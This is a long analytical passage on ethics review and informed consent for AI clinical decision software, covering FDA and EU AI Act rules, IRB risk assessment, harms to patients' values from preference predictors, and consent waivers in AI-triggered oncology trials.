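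Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave the clinician one specific answer instead of a list was a device. The FDA dropped that wording in 2026. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. The agency has not changed its reading of the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA therefore still considers such software a device, but the makers have less reason to expect the agency to insist on the steps that involve a review board.

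On its face, the new policy should change little for value-laden decisions, which usually have more than one reasonable option. For Ruth and Daniel, the two patients with the same brain injury and different values, both the ventilator and comfort care are medically reasonable, so software that recommended only one of them would not qualify for the FDA's leniency. But as Covington notes, the FDA did not explain how developers should judge what is "clinically appropriate". A developer might argue that comfort care is the only appropriate option for Daniel because he dreads dependence. If the FDA accepted that argument, developers could avoid scrutiny of software that recommends a single option based on a confident prediction of the patient's values.

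The exclusion covers only software that supports health professionals, and the FDA says that its existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. A version of the ventilator software made for families would therefore not qualify. A system that acted on its own would not qualify either, because it would not be supporting a professional's decision. But a preference predictor might not be a device at all. Its makers could say that it estimates what a person would want and does not diagnose or treat anything.

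### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some tests whether or not they contribute to generalizable knowledge. Article 60 applies when developers test a system listed as high-risk in Annex III in real-world conditions before putting it on the market or into service. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. A European counterpart of WISeR could therefore fall under Article 60, although WISeR itself is exempt from review in the United States.

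The developer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test may normally last up to six months and be extended by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires the developer to get people's informed consent before they take part. The developer must tell them, among other things, how long the test will last, that they may withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. In the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from August 2, 2026.

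These rules also have gaps. The Act defines real-world testing partly by its aims, which are to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. So a company that simply launches a product is not testing it in this sense, although a high-risk product must meet other requirements. Shopping and writing emails do not by themselves put a consumer agent on the high-risk list. The authority that approves the testing plan is not an ethics committee, though the Act leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require.

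The Common Rule has no direct counterpart to the condition about reversing decisions. Software that triggered ventilator withdrawal on its own could not meet this condition, because nobody can reverse the decision once the patient has died.

### Whether review should follow purpose or effect

Ruth and Daniel face the same risk from the software whether the hospital calls its use a trial or an upgrade. If boards exist to protect people from risks that others choose for them, the duty to review should depend on what happens to those people, not on why the hospital uses the software. The present rule also gives hospitals and companies a reason not to investigate whether a system works, since they can avoid review by never setting out to learn.

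The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has already judged WISeR by its effects. It had to decide whether CMS should have sent Congress the notice that launched the model. HHS argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO rejected that view in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), reasoning that the new process could change the outcome of claims and therefore substantially affected the rights of providers and patients.

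One defence of the purpose test is that research divides a doctor's loyalty. Daniel's doctor should want what is best for him, but a researcher also wants a clean result and may be slow to take him out of his assigned group. That is a good reason to look closely at research, but loyalties are divided outside research too. WISeR's companies earn more when Medicare pays fewer claims, and a company that takes a commission on purchases would earn more if its agent bought more.

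The practical objection is harder to answer. Nearly every change an organisation makes affects people in untested ways. If such effects alone required review, a hospital would need a board's approval to change its visiting hours, and a benefits office would need it to rewrite a form.

HHS made a similar reply when it created the exemption for benefit programs. In 1976, a federal court stopped Georgia from charging Medicaid patients part of the cost of their care until a board reviewed the project, because the regulations at the time covered it. HHS later changed the regulations. Its *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects* (1983) records about fifty comments, most of them against the change. A presidential commission on medical ethics objected that officials who run a program are not independent reviewers, and suggested keeping board review for projects that would reduce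 some people's benefits.

HHS answered that "many, if not most" of the projects could be construed as reducing benefits in some way, so the commission's version would not remove the burden. It added that board members were experts in biomedical and behavioral research, not benefit programs, and that officials regularly made similar decisions without a board.

The objection succeeds against a rule that would cover every intervention, but it is weaker against a rule limited to delegated, value-laden decisions that are hard to undo. Under the narrower rule, a board would review software that withdrew ventilators, regardless of how the hospital introduced it, but not an agent that reorders printer paper. The ventilator software in the original trial only advises, so the board would not review it unless the rule also covered estimates that strongly influence such decisions.

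The 1983 reply also fits WISeR less well than it fits the projects HHS had in mind. HHS was relying on officials who knew the programs and were responsible for running them. CMS officials designed WISeR and audit the companies, but the companies review the individual requests and share in the savings.

HHS kept one safeguard based on effects. In 1983 it promised to consider the dangers to participants and to require written consent where it found any. A funding law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on funding certain experiments involving human participants*, still restricts spending on experimental programs that the head of HHS or a court finds dangerous to a participant's physical, mental or emotional well-being. Unless someone sues, HHS decides whether a program is dangerous, even though one of its own agencies may be running it.

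HHS could go further without a new statute. The Common Rule lets the head of an agency require review of research that would otherwise be exempt, so HHS could send projects like WISeR to a board. That power does not extend to privately funded consumer agents, and it would not clearly cover the hospital's upgrade, which is not research. To include those cases, lawmakers would have to specify in advance which decisions are value-laden. That would be difficult even for an ordinary decision like renewing a cholesterol drug, which is value-laden for only some patients.

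## What a review board can and cannot judge

The ventilator trial raises no such doubts about coverage. How well a board could judge its protocol depends on what members can learn from the protocol and which harms they may consider under the rules.

### The ventilator protocol, question by question

The MRCT Center wrote its seven questions to help boards decide how closely to review a protocol. The answers for the ventilator trial leave much unresolved.

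| Question | What the board learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it research? | Yes. The researchers want results that other hospitals can use. | Whether this hospital plans to adopt the software whatever the result |
| 2. Does it involve human participants? | Yes, 200 patients. | What the trial will do to relatives, who may not count as participants |
| 3. What is the AI for? | It is the intervention under test. | How strongly the estimate will sway doctors and families |
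| 4. What is known about the algorithm? | Who built it, for what use, and how they validated it | Whether results from people who could answer hold for people who cannot |
| 5. Has anyone analysed the risks? | The makers' view of bias, privacy and effects on clinical decisions | How many patients will get a choice they would have rejected |
| 6. Is it exempt? | No. It is neither brief nor harmless. | Whether the makers' earlier work on old records, which perhaps no board saw, was sound |
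| 7. Is the risk more than minimal? | Yes, so the full board must review it. | How to weigh a death that the patient might have wanted |

The fourth and fifth questions matter most here. If the protocol says too little about the algorithm, the board should ask for more. The MRCT Center warns that boards may not get complete information about proprietary systems, and advises them to consult outsiders on matters they do not understand. A statistician could check the validation figures, but it is less clear whom the board should consult about whether a woman's old emails reveal what she would want after a brain injury.

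The framework also has separate questions for three stages of a system's development. In the discovery stage, the makers gather data and build the algorithm. A board should ask where the data came from, whether people agreed to this use of it, and whether anyone could trace it back to them. Boards have long experience with such questions. The MRCT Center suggests classing data as "linkable" or "not linkable", because language models make it easier to identify people from records without names. That advice suits private letters, which describe friends and events that an acquaintance would recognise.

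In the translation stage, the makers validate the system, and the board looks at measures such as accuracy and the rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose the makers asked 400 healthy volunteers whether they would want a ventilator after a severe brain injury, and the software correctly predicted 320 of the answers. The board would learn that the software is 80% accurate at predicting what healthy people say about an injury they have only imagined, but not how accurate it is for the people in the trial.

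The deployment stage covers studies in which the output can affect someone's care. Here the board should ask who will review each output before anyone acts on it, how the researchers will train staff, and whether the algorithm will change during the trial. The ventilator protocol appears to do well, since a doctor and the family see every estimate and make the decision themselves. But the doctor can check the estimate only against any written instructions and what the family says, and the makers built the software because families can be wrong.

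The MRCT Center also wants safeguards against over-reliance on AI and deference to its recommendations. The board could require each family to state its own view before seeing the estimate. The researchers could then count how many families changed their minds, which would at least show how much the software influenced them.

### A harm with no medical sign

Suppose the software estimates only a 15% chance that Ruth would want to stay on the ventilator. Her sons, who were unsure, accept the estimate. The doctors withdraw the ventilator, treat her pain and let her die. Nothing went medically wrong, since comfort care was a reasonable option and the staff provided it well, but Ruth would have wanted to live.

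This is a harm to a person's values. Because of the study, someone gets a medically acceptable option, competently carried out, that conflicts with what they care about. The framework hardly mentions this kind of harm. Its closest passages, on autonomy and human oversight, mostly concern who makes the decision. In Ruth's case, her sons made the decision after a doctor had reviewed the estimate.

Ordinary safety monitoring would probably miss the harm too. Researchers watch for adverse events, such as an unexpected death, but everyone expects a patient like Ruth to die once the ventilator is removed. If the software made the opposite mistake with Daniel and he survived, a trial that measured survival would count him as a success.

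The board would want figures like these invented ones. Without the software, doctors and families choose against the patient's values in 30 of 100 cases. With it, they get 12 of those 30 right but 7 of the other 70 wrong. The total falls from 30 to 25, so the software helps on balance, but seven patients are worse off because of the trial. Drug trials also hurt some people while helping more, but a drug's side effects usually cause symptoms that a doctor can record. None of these seven patients can complain, and their families may believe that they chose well.

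Ruth never felt or learned anything, but medicine doesn't usually take that to mean a patient wasn't harmed. If a patient has refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, a doctor who gives one while the patient is unconscious does something seriously wrong, even if the patient recovers and never finds out. Perhaps that is a wrong rather than a harm. But if the board left such wrongs out when weighing risks of harm against benefits, it would treat a trial that often overrode people's values the same as one that never did.

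Some harms to values are small enough to count as minimal risk, which the Common Rule defines by comparison with daily life and routine examinations. People often get something they did not want because someone else guessed wrong, as when a husband orders for his wife in a restaurant, and an AI agent that buys the wrong coffee does no more harm than that. An unwanted renewal of a cholesterol drug might also qualify if the patient can easily ask a doctor about stopping it.

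The ventilator trial carries far more than minimal risk. Its researchers could argue that relatives already misjudge some patients' wishes, so the risk of a wrong decision about life support is part of daily life for people in intensive care. The regulation does not specify whose daily life it means. But on this reading, researchers could add more risk for patients who were already in more danger and still call it minimal, so the sickest people would have the least protection.

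Risk is harder to classify when neither option is likely to kill anyone. Suppose software recommends whether people with dementia should go home from hospital or move to a nursing home, in cases where doctors consider both safe. Leaving home for good may be what some of these patients dread most. An analysis limited to bias, privacy and clinical effects would leave out that dread and might find only minimal risk. If the study also appeared on HHS's list for expedited review, one experienced board member could approve it.

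A board can deal with this without a new regulation. The MRCT Center offers its list of risks as examples, so board members can ask researchers to include harm to people's values as another risk. The researchers would then have to explain how much the choice matters to the people concerned, whether those people could reverse it, and how anyone would notice a mistake.

### Effects that the board must leave out

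Some harms fall outside a review board's remit even if the board can foresee them. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The regulation's one example is the effects of research on public policy.

If the ventilator trial went well, other hospitals might buy the software. At the invented rates above, using it for 10,000 patients a year would correct 1,200 wrong choices and cause 700 new ones. The board is not allowed to count those 700 against the trial, or the possibility that doctors elsewhere will come to rely on the estimate and spend less time asking families what the patient was like.

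The clause excludes the effects of applying the trial's findings, but some effects beyond the patient's body come from running the trial itself. If doctors in the trial defer too readily to the estimate, their own patients bear the risk, and the board must count it. A daughter who learns that the software disagreed with her may feel guilty for years, and this too would result from running the trial. But the board has to weigh risks to subjects, so her distress does not count unless the researchers also study her. The clause does exclude effects on the families of later patients.

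The board weighs the risks against the benefits to subjects and "the importance of the knowledge", which is important largely because hospitals could use it. The board can therefore treat the 1,200 corrected choices as a reason to approve the trial, but cannot count the 700 wrong ones against it.

A defender of the clause could reply that knowledge of harm is valuable too, since a trial that exposed the 700 errors would deter hospitals from buying the software. That is true if the trial can detect such errors and someone examines the results before hospitals buy it. The FDA will not examine them if a preference predictor is not a medical device.

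The regulation does not explain the clause, but its history suggests two reasons. One is that boards exist to protect subjects. In a 1978 report in the Federal Register, the commission that wrote the Belmont Report called IRB review the primary mechanism for protecting subjects' rights. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) traces the narrow focus of many ethics reviews to the history of medical experiments on vulnerable people.

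The other likely reason is to keep boards out of politics. A member who opposed a welfare reform could otherwise vote against a study of it for fear that the results would help the reform's supporters. Officials were considering such studies when they drafted the rules. A 1979 draft, reproduced by the National Academies, included an option to exempt large-scale research on the effects of proposed social or economic change.

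The political reason also applies to the ventilator trial. A member who believes that life must be preserved whatever its quality might vote against the trial for fear that hospitals will withdraw more ventilators. Another might support it because withdrawing ventilators saves money. This is a good argument against letting the board veto a trial over its long-range effects, but someone else could still examine those effects before the trial begins.

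### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has had a separate panel for this purpose, the Ethics and Society Review, since 2020 (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, in *ESR*). Applicants for grants from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, must describe their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the world. They must also explain which design decisions will reduce those risks. The organisers added the second requirement after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

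At least two faculty members from different fields read each proposal, and the panel can ask for changes. In its first year, it reviewed a plan for AI tutoring systems and asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing the systems for classrooms with a teacher present. The institute released money only after the review was complete, but the institute still made the final decision.

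The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Lead researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging, but Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review. A change to a study's design also does not prove that the change prevented any harm.

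By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was the most common risk, found in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). The review is still running, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* required a one-page statement with each application and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

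In one of the institute's own examples, which resembles the ventilator software, researchers building a decision tool promise that it will augment clinicians' judgment, not replace it. The panel might answer that this principle is not enough and ask how the design puts it into practice. The makers of the ventilator software could promise to sell it only to hospitals where families give their own view before they see the estimate. An IRB could require that procedure during the trial, but the clause gives it little basis for asking what happens after the trial.

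The Stanford panel depends on control of funding, so it would never see a trial funded by the software's makers. It also leaves risks to research participants to the IRB. If the IRB overlooked the harm to Ruth, the panel would not necessarily catch it.

### What carries over from eye screening

Experts disagree about whether AI needs different treatment from other medical interventions. Nichol and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers repeated rounds of questions and sees a summary of earlier answers. Of the 14 experts who agreed to take part, 12 answered an open-ended survey, 10 rated statements drawn from the answers, and 13 contributed to a final meeting. The researchers counted a statement as consensus if at least 80% agreed on their ratings.

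The panel split evenly on the statement that evaluating clinical AI is not significantly different from evaluating any other clinical intervention. It also split over two possible differences: that results for AI may not transfer to other places or populations, and that they depend more on matters such as access to later care. At the meeting, the experts agreed that some differences exist, but not on how large they are or whether they justify changing the ethical framework.

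An even split among ten people is weak evidence of what experts in general think. But the disagreement is understandable if the answer depends on the AI system, and it may be different for eye screening than for preference prediction.

The study ended with nine recommendations. Most apply in some form to the ventilator trial.

| Recommendation | In the ventilator trial |
|---|---|
| Describe the training and validation data | Applies. The board can ask whose writings and choices the makers used. |
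| Assess bias before deployment | Applies in part. Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing which estimates were wrong. |
| Test performance across clinical settings | Applies. Hospitals differ in how their staff talk to families. |
| Address existing inequities | Applies. Estimates may be worse for people who left few records or writings. |
| Involve the people affected | Applies in part. Relatives and survivors of brain injury can advise, but the patients cannot. |
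| Strengthen informed consent | Applies in part, since someone else must consent for the patient. |
| Compare the AI with existing care | Applies in part. Doctors and families deciding unaided are the comparison, but no examination shows who was right. |
| Check access to follow-up care | Applies. A family that chooses the ventilator may need to find a place in long-term care. |
| Assess costs | Applies, with a conflict of interest. Estimates that favour comfort care may save the hospital money. |

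Most of the recommendations that apply only in part depend on there being a right answer or a patient who can speak. Researchers had a reference standard based on clinical outcomes for the eye-screening software, but there is none for the ventilator trial. One panellist pointed out that the eye-screening software had proved more accurate than a human clinician.

Sullivan thinks the recommendations leave investigators too much discretion. She wants protocols to set thresholds in advance and state what will happen if the system crosses them. For example, researchers might have to restrict or stop using a system that performed worse for one group. The ventilator researchers could not set a threshold for wrong estimates without knowing which ones were wrong, but they could set one for disagreement and pause the trial if families from one ethnic group rejected the estimate twice as often as other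 families. The board could then investigate whether the software was biased, which the difference alone would not prove.

Several panellists also worried that AI could become a cheaper, lower tier of care for people with few resources. In intensive care, patients with no relatives may be the most exposed to this. A hospital could come to treat the estimate as the patient's own view because nobody else was there to speak for them. A board can raise this under the existing requirement of fair selection, for example by asking whether the researchers will enrol such patients and who will speak for them.

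Between 60% and 80% of the panel agreed on the need for a new ethical framework that does more to anticipate an AI tool's downstream implications. A review board can already consider some of these, such as whether a child who screens positive in the trial can see an eye doctor. It cannot consider the software's effect on later patients while the clause on long-range effects remains in force.

### A central state board with a deadline

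A hospital's own board may see a protocol like this once in several years, so its members have little chance to gain experience. One remedy is a central board that reviews many such protocols. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, proposes one in *The AI Medical Services Act*, a 2026 model bill for US states. Under the bill, states would license AI services as a kind of healthcare provider, beginning with a provisional period of up to two years in a regulatory sandbox. The state's licensing board would set up a central IRB to give companies in the sandbox quick, inexpensive reviews.

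Each company would first declare whether its data collection was research on human subjects under the Common Rule, and an ethicist would have to approve that declaration. If it was research, the company would need approval from the state IRB or an accredited outside board before collecting data. The state IRB would have 30 days to decide after receiving a complete protocol.

The licensing board would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and 90 more to decide, with another 30 if the project needed full ethical review, so a company could wait up to 150 days. If the board missed its deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence once it swore that it met the minimum requirements, including those on insurance and safety. That licence would last 90 days or until the board decided, whichever came first.

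The Cicero Institute argues that delay also does harm, because patients already suffer from shortages of doctors and long waits. This is a fair point about prescription renewals in a county with few doctors, but a weaker one about life support decisions, where a shortage of doctors is not the main problem.

Thirty days may be enough for an experienced board with adequate staff. The more serious objection is that the state IRB might not be independent. The body responsible for it would also license the companies and fund itself partly from their fees, and the governor could remove its members at any time. That body would have to presume that AI services within the law's scope are authorised unless someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data, and harms to values produce little such data.

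As worded, the bill might also let a company start treating patients while an ethics board is still considering its research. The company needs ethical approval to collect research data, but the automatic licence depends on the licensing board's deadline. If it did start early, reviewers would face the same problem as with the hospital that switched its software on for everyone.

The original ventilator trial would probably stay with the hospital's own board, because the bill exempts software that informs a professional's judgment without replacing it. A version that withdrew ventilators under a doctor's supervision would need a licence, and its operator would have to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". That duty might not protect people's values, because an operator could conclude that Ruth and Daniel had the same clinical interests and give them the same treatment.

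## Who can consent to having a machine decide

Even after a board approves the ventilator trial, the researchers cannot enrol a patient until someone consents. *Data over dialogue* takes its definition of informed consent from the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: a person's autonomous authorisation of a medical intervention or of taking part in research. A system that decides for people adds something else to agree to, so there are three consents to keep apart:

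- **Study consent** is agreement to take part in the research.
- **Treatment consent** is agreement to the treatment itself.
- **Delegation consent** is agreement that a system, rather than a person, will choose.

Suppose a clinic invites Maria, who takes a cholesterol drug, to join a study of "a digital service for repeat prescriptions". She signs the form and takes the pills every month. The form omits that software approves each renewal and that no doctor reviews its decisions. When Maria reports muscle pain, the software weighs the pain against her risk of a heart attack and renews the same dose. Maria has consented to the study and to the treatment, but she thought her doctor was making that judgment. Had she known otherwise, she might have asked for an appointment.

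*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on autonomous diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, treats a patient's right to know about such software, refuse it or ask for human review as an extension of established consent principles. The Common Rule, as published in the eCFR, supports part of this. Researchers must describe the study's procedures, identify the experimental ones and give people the information that a reasonable person would want. They must also let subjects leave at any time. But they need not let subjects who refuse the AI stay in the study and have a doctor decide instead.

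Patients differ on how much they want to know about the use of AI in their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 participants, two-thirds of the group, thought it important to be told about every use, though some did not mind not being told about its use in appointment scheduling. A patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he never asks about. The comparison is fair when software helps a doctor decide, but it does not fit Maria's case, in which no doctor made the decision.

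### What 114 consent documents contained

Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, studied what researchers tell participants. In June 2025 they searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, for AI trials with public consent documents, and found 114. They checked the documents against international standards, measured their length and reading difficulty, and scored each trial's risk, partly by how much autonomy the AI had.

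| Finding | Documents (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Did not disclose the AI's type or use | 66 (58%) |
| Did not mention any risks | 21 (18%) |
| Did not mention ethics review | 16 (14%) |
| Did not explain what happens to a person's data after withdrawal | 51 (45%) |
| Let participants choose what happens to that data | 4 (4%) |
| Met the limits for both length and reading difficulty | 16 (14%) |

The length limit was 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading, and the difficulty limit was roughly the reading level of someone starting college. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. Only one document had a picture explaining what the AI did.

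Researchers often gave the public registry details about the AI that they left out of the consent form. Only 34 registry entries omitted the AI method, so this happened in at least 32 trials.

How much this matters depends on the trial. Su and colleagues rated 62 of the trials as low risk and only three as high risk. Someone whose scan passes through an extra image-analysis program loses little by not knowing that it uses deep learning. Maria needed to know what the software decided, and the words "deep learning" would not have told her. Su and colleagues' proposed checklist would cover this, since it includes disclosing the AI's role and whether its outputs are advisory or directly determine clinical actions. It does not include offering a human decision instead, so a participant who objected to the delegation could still only leave the trial.

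The registry's documents may also differ from the ones patients signed, and staff may have explained more in conversation. Su and colleagues did not test what participants understood.

### When the system would correct the person who consents

The patients in the ventilator trial cannot give any of the three consents. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults also lack decision-making capacity when key medical decisions are due.

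US rules let a legally authorised representative enrol a patient who cannot consent. State law usually determines who that is; if it does not, the hospital applies its policy for consent to ordinary treatment. University of Utah IRB's *Ethical Considerations for Surrogate Consent* (2025) gives first priority to a person appointed by the patient or a court, followed by the spouse, an adult child, a parent and an adult sibling, with grandparents and grandchildren last. If a study carries more than minimal risk but may benefit the patient, the board generally accepts only an appointed person, a spouse or an adult child, and requires a compelling reason to accept a parent or sibling.

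The requirement of a possible benefit is awkward for the ventilator trial, because the researchers would have to argue that a patient benefits from getting the decision she would have made, even if that decision is to die.

In a drug trial, Ruth's elder son would judge whether his mother would have joined, and the drug would then act on her body. The preference predictor instead influences him, and the researchers need his permission to test whether it improves on his judgment. His answer may have little to do with what Ruth would have wanted. He might refuse because he is certain he knows her mind, or because he fears the prediction will differ from his own judgment. He might also agree because he cannot bear to decide alone. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that substituted judgment is often very stressful for relatives.

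The software may not relieve Ruth's son. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a hypothetical case in which an algorithm suggests dialysis for a patient whose family does not believe it will help. Ruth's son could withdraw her from the study at any time, but he would still know the software's estimate.

The conflict could also distort the results. If confident relatives tend to refuse, the trial will mostly enrol families who are unsure. Even if the result is good, researchers would learn little about families who are confident but wrong, and the people those families decide for may have the most to gain from a correction.

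How serious the conflict is depends on whether the software supplements the family's judgment or replaces it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* reports that Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler suggest using predictions as a supplement, while Hubbard and Greenblum argue that predictors should replace relatives if the predictors are more accurate and less biased. Ruth's son can read and disregard an estimate that only supplements his judgment, but if the software replaces him, by signing he gives up his own authority to decide. The Common Rule allows a representative to consent to a subject's participation in research procedures, but it is not obvious that someone whose authority comes from being close to the patient may pass it to a program.

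Researchers could at least make the conflict visible by enrolling the relatives as subjects too. Ruth's son would then sign one form for his mother and another for himself, and staff could discuss the two decisions separately.

### Alternatives to relying on the relative

People can consent to research in advance, while they are well. Utah's advance directive covers whether a surrogate may consent to medical research. A fuller version could also cover whether software may read the person's emails, and whose decision prevails if the software's differs from the family's. One participant in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a study in which people trained an AI that might later speak for them, wanted the AI to make a suggestion and a person to decide. A written instruction like that would be good evidence about whether a person consents to delegating decisions to AI.

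A patient's recorded wish can already overturn a relative's consent to research. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Obtain Surrogate’s Research Consent for Critically Ill Patient*, reports a case in which a surrogate agreed to research although the patient had told her doctor that she never wanted to take part. The doctor had noted this in her medical record. When the hospital's ethicists showed the surrogate the entry, the surrogate withdrew consent.

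But few people leave instructions. In another article by Kusterbeck, the bioethicist David Wendler estimates that only about 20% of people have named a surrogate as part of planning their care, and presumably far fewer have considered preference predictors. A trial limited to people who had considered them would exclude most of the patients for whom hospitals might want the software. People also misjudge how they will react to illness. According to Bioethics Today, many who acquire a serious disability find life better than they had expected.

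With deferred consent, researchers enrol the patient at once and ask for permission afterwards. This suits a drug that must be given within minutes, when the alternative is to do no research. In the ventilator trial, the family would already have seen the estimate before anyone asked for consent. If the doctors had withdrawn the ventilator by then, a refusal would come too late to protect the patient.

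**The emergency exception.** Under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24), a board may approve an FDA-regulated study without everyone's consent if all of these conditions hold, among others:

- The patients are in a life-threatening situation, and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- Their condition prevents them from consenting.
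- The researchers must intervene before a representative could feasibly consent.
- There is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.
- Taking part may benefit the patients directly.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise.

The researchers must also consult the local community, publish their plans and later their results, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must try to reach a representative in time or, failing that, give another family member a chance to object. Afterwards, someone must tell the patient or family about the study as soon as feasible and explain that they can end the patient's participation, a duty that resembles deferred consent.

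The ventilator trial meets some of these conditions but not the one on timing. Doctors can usually keep a patient on the ventilator while they find a relative, and the trial needs a relative there to see the estimate. The researchers would also have to describe a son's judgment about his mother as an unsatisfactory treatment. A board could still use community consultation to ask local people, while they are well, whether they would want such software used. Their answers would be useful but would not count as any patient's consent.

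An independent advocate with no stake in the trial could speak for the patient. Hospital ethicists already do something similar when two surrogates disagree about research. In the process Kusterbeck describes, they meet each surrogate separately and then both together, and if the disagreement persists, the patient does not join the study. An advocate would have no judgment of their own to defend against the software. But the advocate has never met Ruth and would have to question her sons or read her letters, much as the software does. The advocate would also need authority from the law or a court to sign for her.

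If the software only informs the family, it is probably best to let a relative consent, allow an advocate to object, and treat a patient's recorded refusal as final. Only the patient's advance consent seems sufficient for software that would replace the family, and few patients will have given it.

### Waiving consent, and the Pennsylvania trial

In many trials of software, nobody asks the patients or their relatives, because the board has waived consent. Under section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule, it may do so if it finds that:

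1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, subjects or their representatives will receive further relevant information afterwards.

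The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia advises researchers seeking a waiver of consent that they must show the research itself would be impracticable without the waiver. Showing that it would be impracticable to get consent is not enough. The FDA adopted a similar waiver for minimal-risk studies in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023). The ventilator trial could not use either waiver because its risk is far more than minimal.

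A trial at the University of Pennsylvania is harder to judge. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to get more cancer doctors to hold serious illness conversations, in which they discuss a patient's prognosis, goals and wishes. Every Thursday an algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians then received a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest risks, all at least 10%. They also received a weekly comparison with their colleagues and, unless they opted out, a text message on the morning of each listed appointment.

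The trial covered nine clinics, which the researchers combined into eight groups. All the groups worked as usual for four weeks. Two groups then started the program every four weeks, in random order, until all eight had it. The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The share of analysed patient encounters that included a conversation rose from 1.3% to 4.6% overall, and from 3.6% to 15.2% for high-risk patients.

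The university's board waived consent because the study evaluated a health system initiative and posed minimal risk to clinicians and patients. There is a good case for the waiver, since the algorithm only suggested whom to talk to, the clinician chose whether to have the conversation, and the patient could respond. Patients who wanted more chemotherapy afterwards could still ask for it, so the study left consent to treatment intact. Asking for consent to the study might also have spoiled the comparison, because the researchers would have had to approach thousands of people in advance or tell the listed ones that software had singled them out as more likely to die.

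The effect on welfare is harder to judge. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the program for 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. Among high-risk patients, the share of encounters with a serious illness conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The raw figures imply that the odds fell by about 30%, but the adjusted estimate was 75%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not differ significantly.

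Manz and colleagues treat the fall in late chemotherapy as a reduction in low-value care. For many patients it probably was, but the study did not measure mood or quality of life, and a lower rate of treatment does not show that more patients got what they wanted.

The reminders later became routine at the cancer center. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a successor trial that used them as the baseline for 4,450 high-risk patients. Adding a short questionnaire for patients together with comparisons between clinicians and their colleagues raised the share of patients with a documented conversation from 11.2% to 14.1%. Neither addition worked alone. Of the patients who answered the questionnaire, 62% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Some of them might see less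 treatment near death as a loss.

The board waived consent again, although the researchers sent the questionnaire to about half the patients. CHOP warns that if researchers telephone some subjects with a questionnaire, getting consent for the whole study becomes practicable. CHOP's example is a study of existing records, but the reasoning seems to apply here too.

A trial in Tennessee came closer to delegating a decision to software. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used a scoring algorithm based on national guidelines to refer patients to palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress. Unless the doctor opted out within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient to offer a visit. Among 562 patients, 44% in the clinics with automatic referral completed a visit, compared with 8% in the other clinics. The researchers obtained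 consent for their quality-of-life surveys, but the ethics boards waived it for the referrals. Patients could therefore agree to the visit and the survey without anyone asking them whether software should make the referral. The software had only slight authority, since both doctor and patient could refuse.

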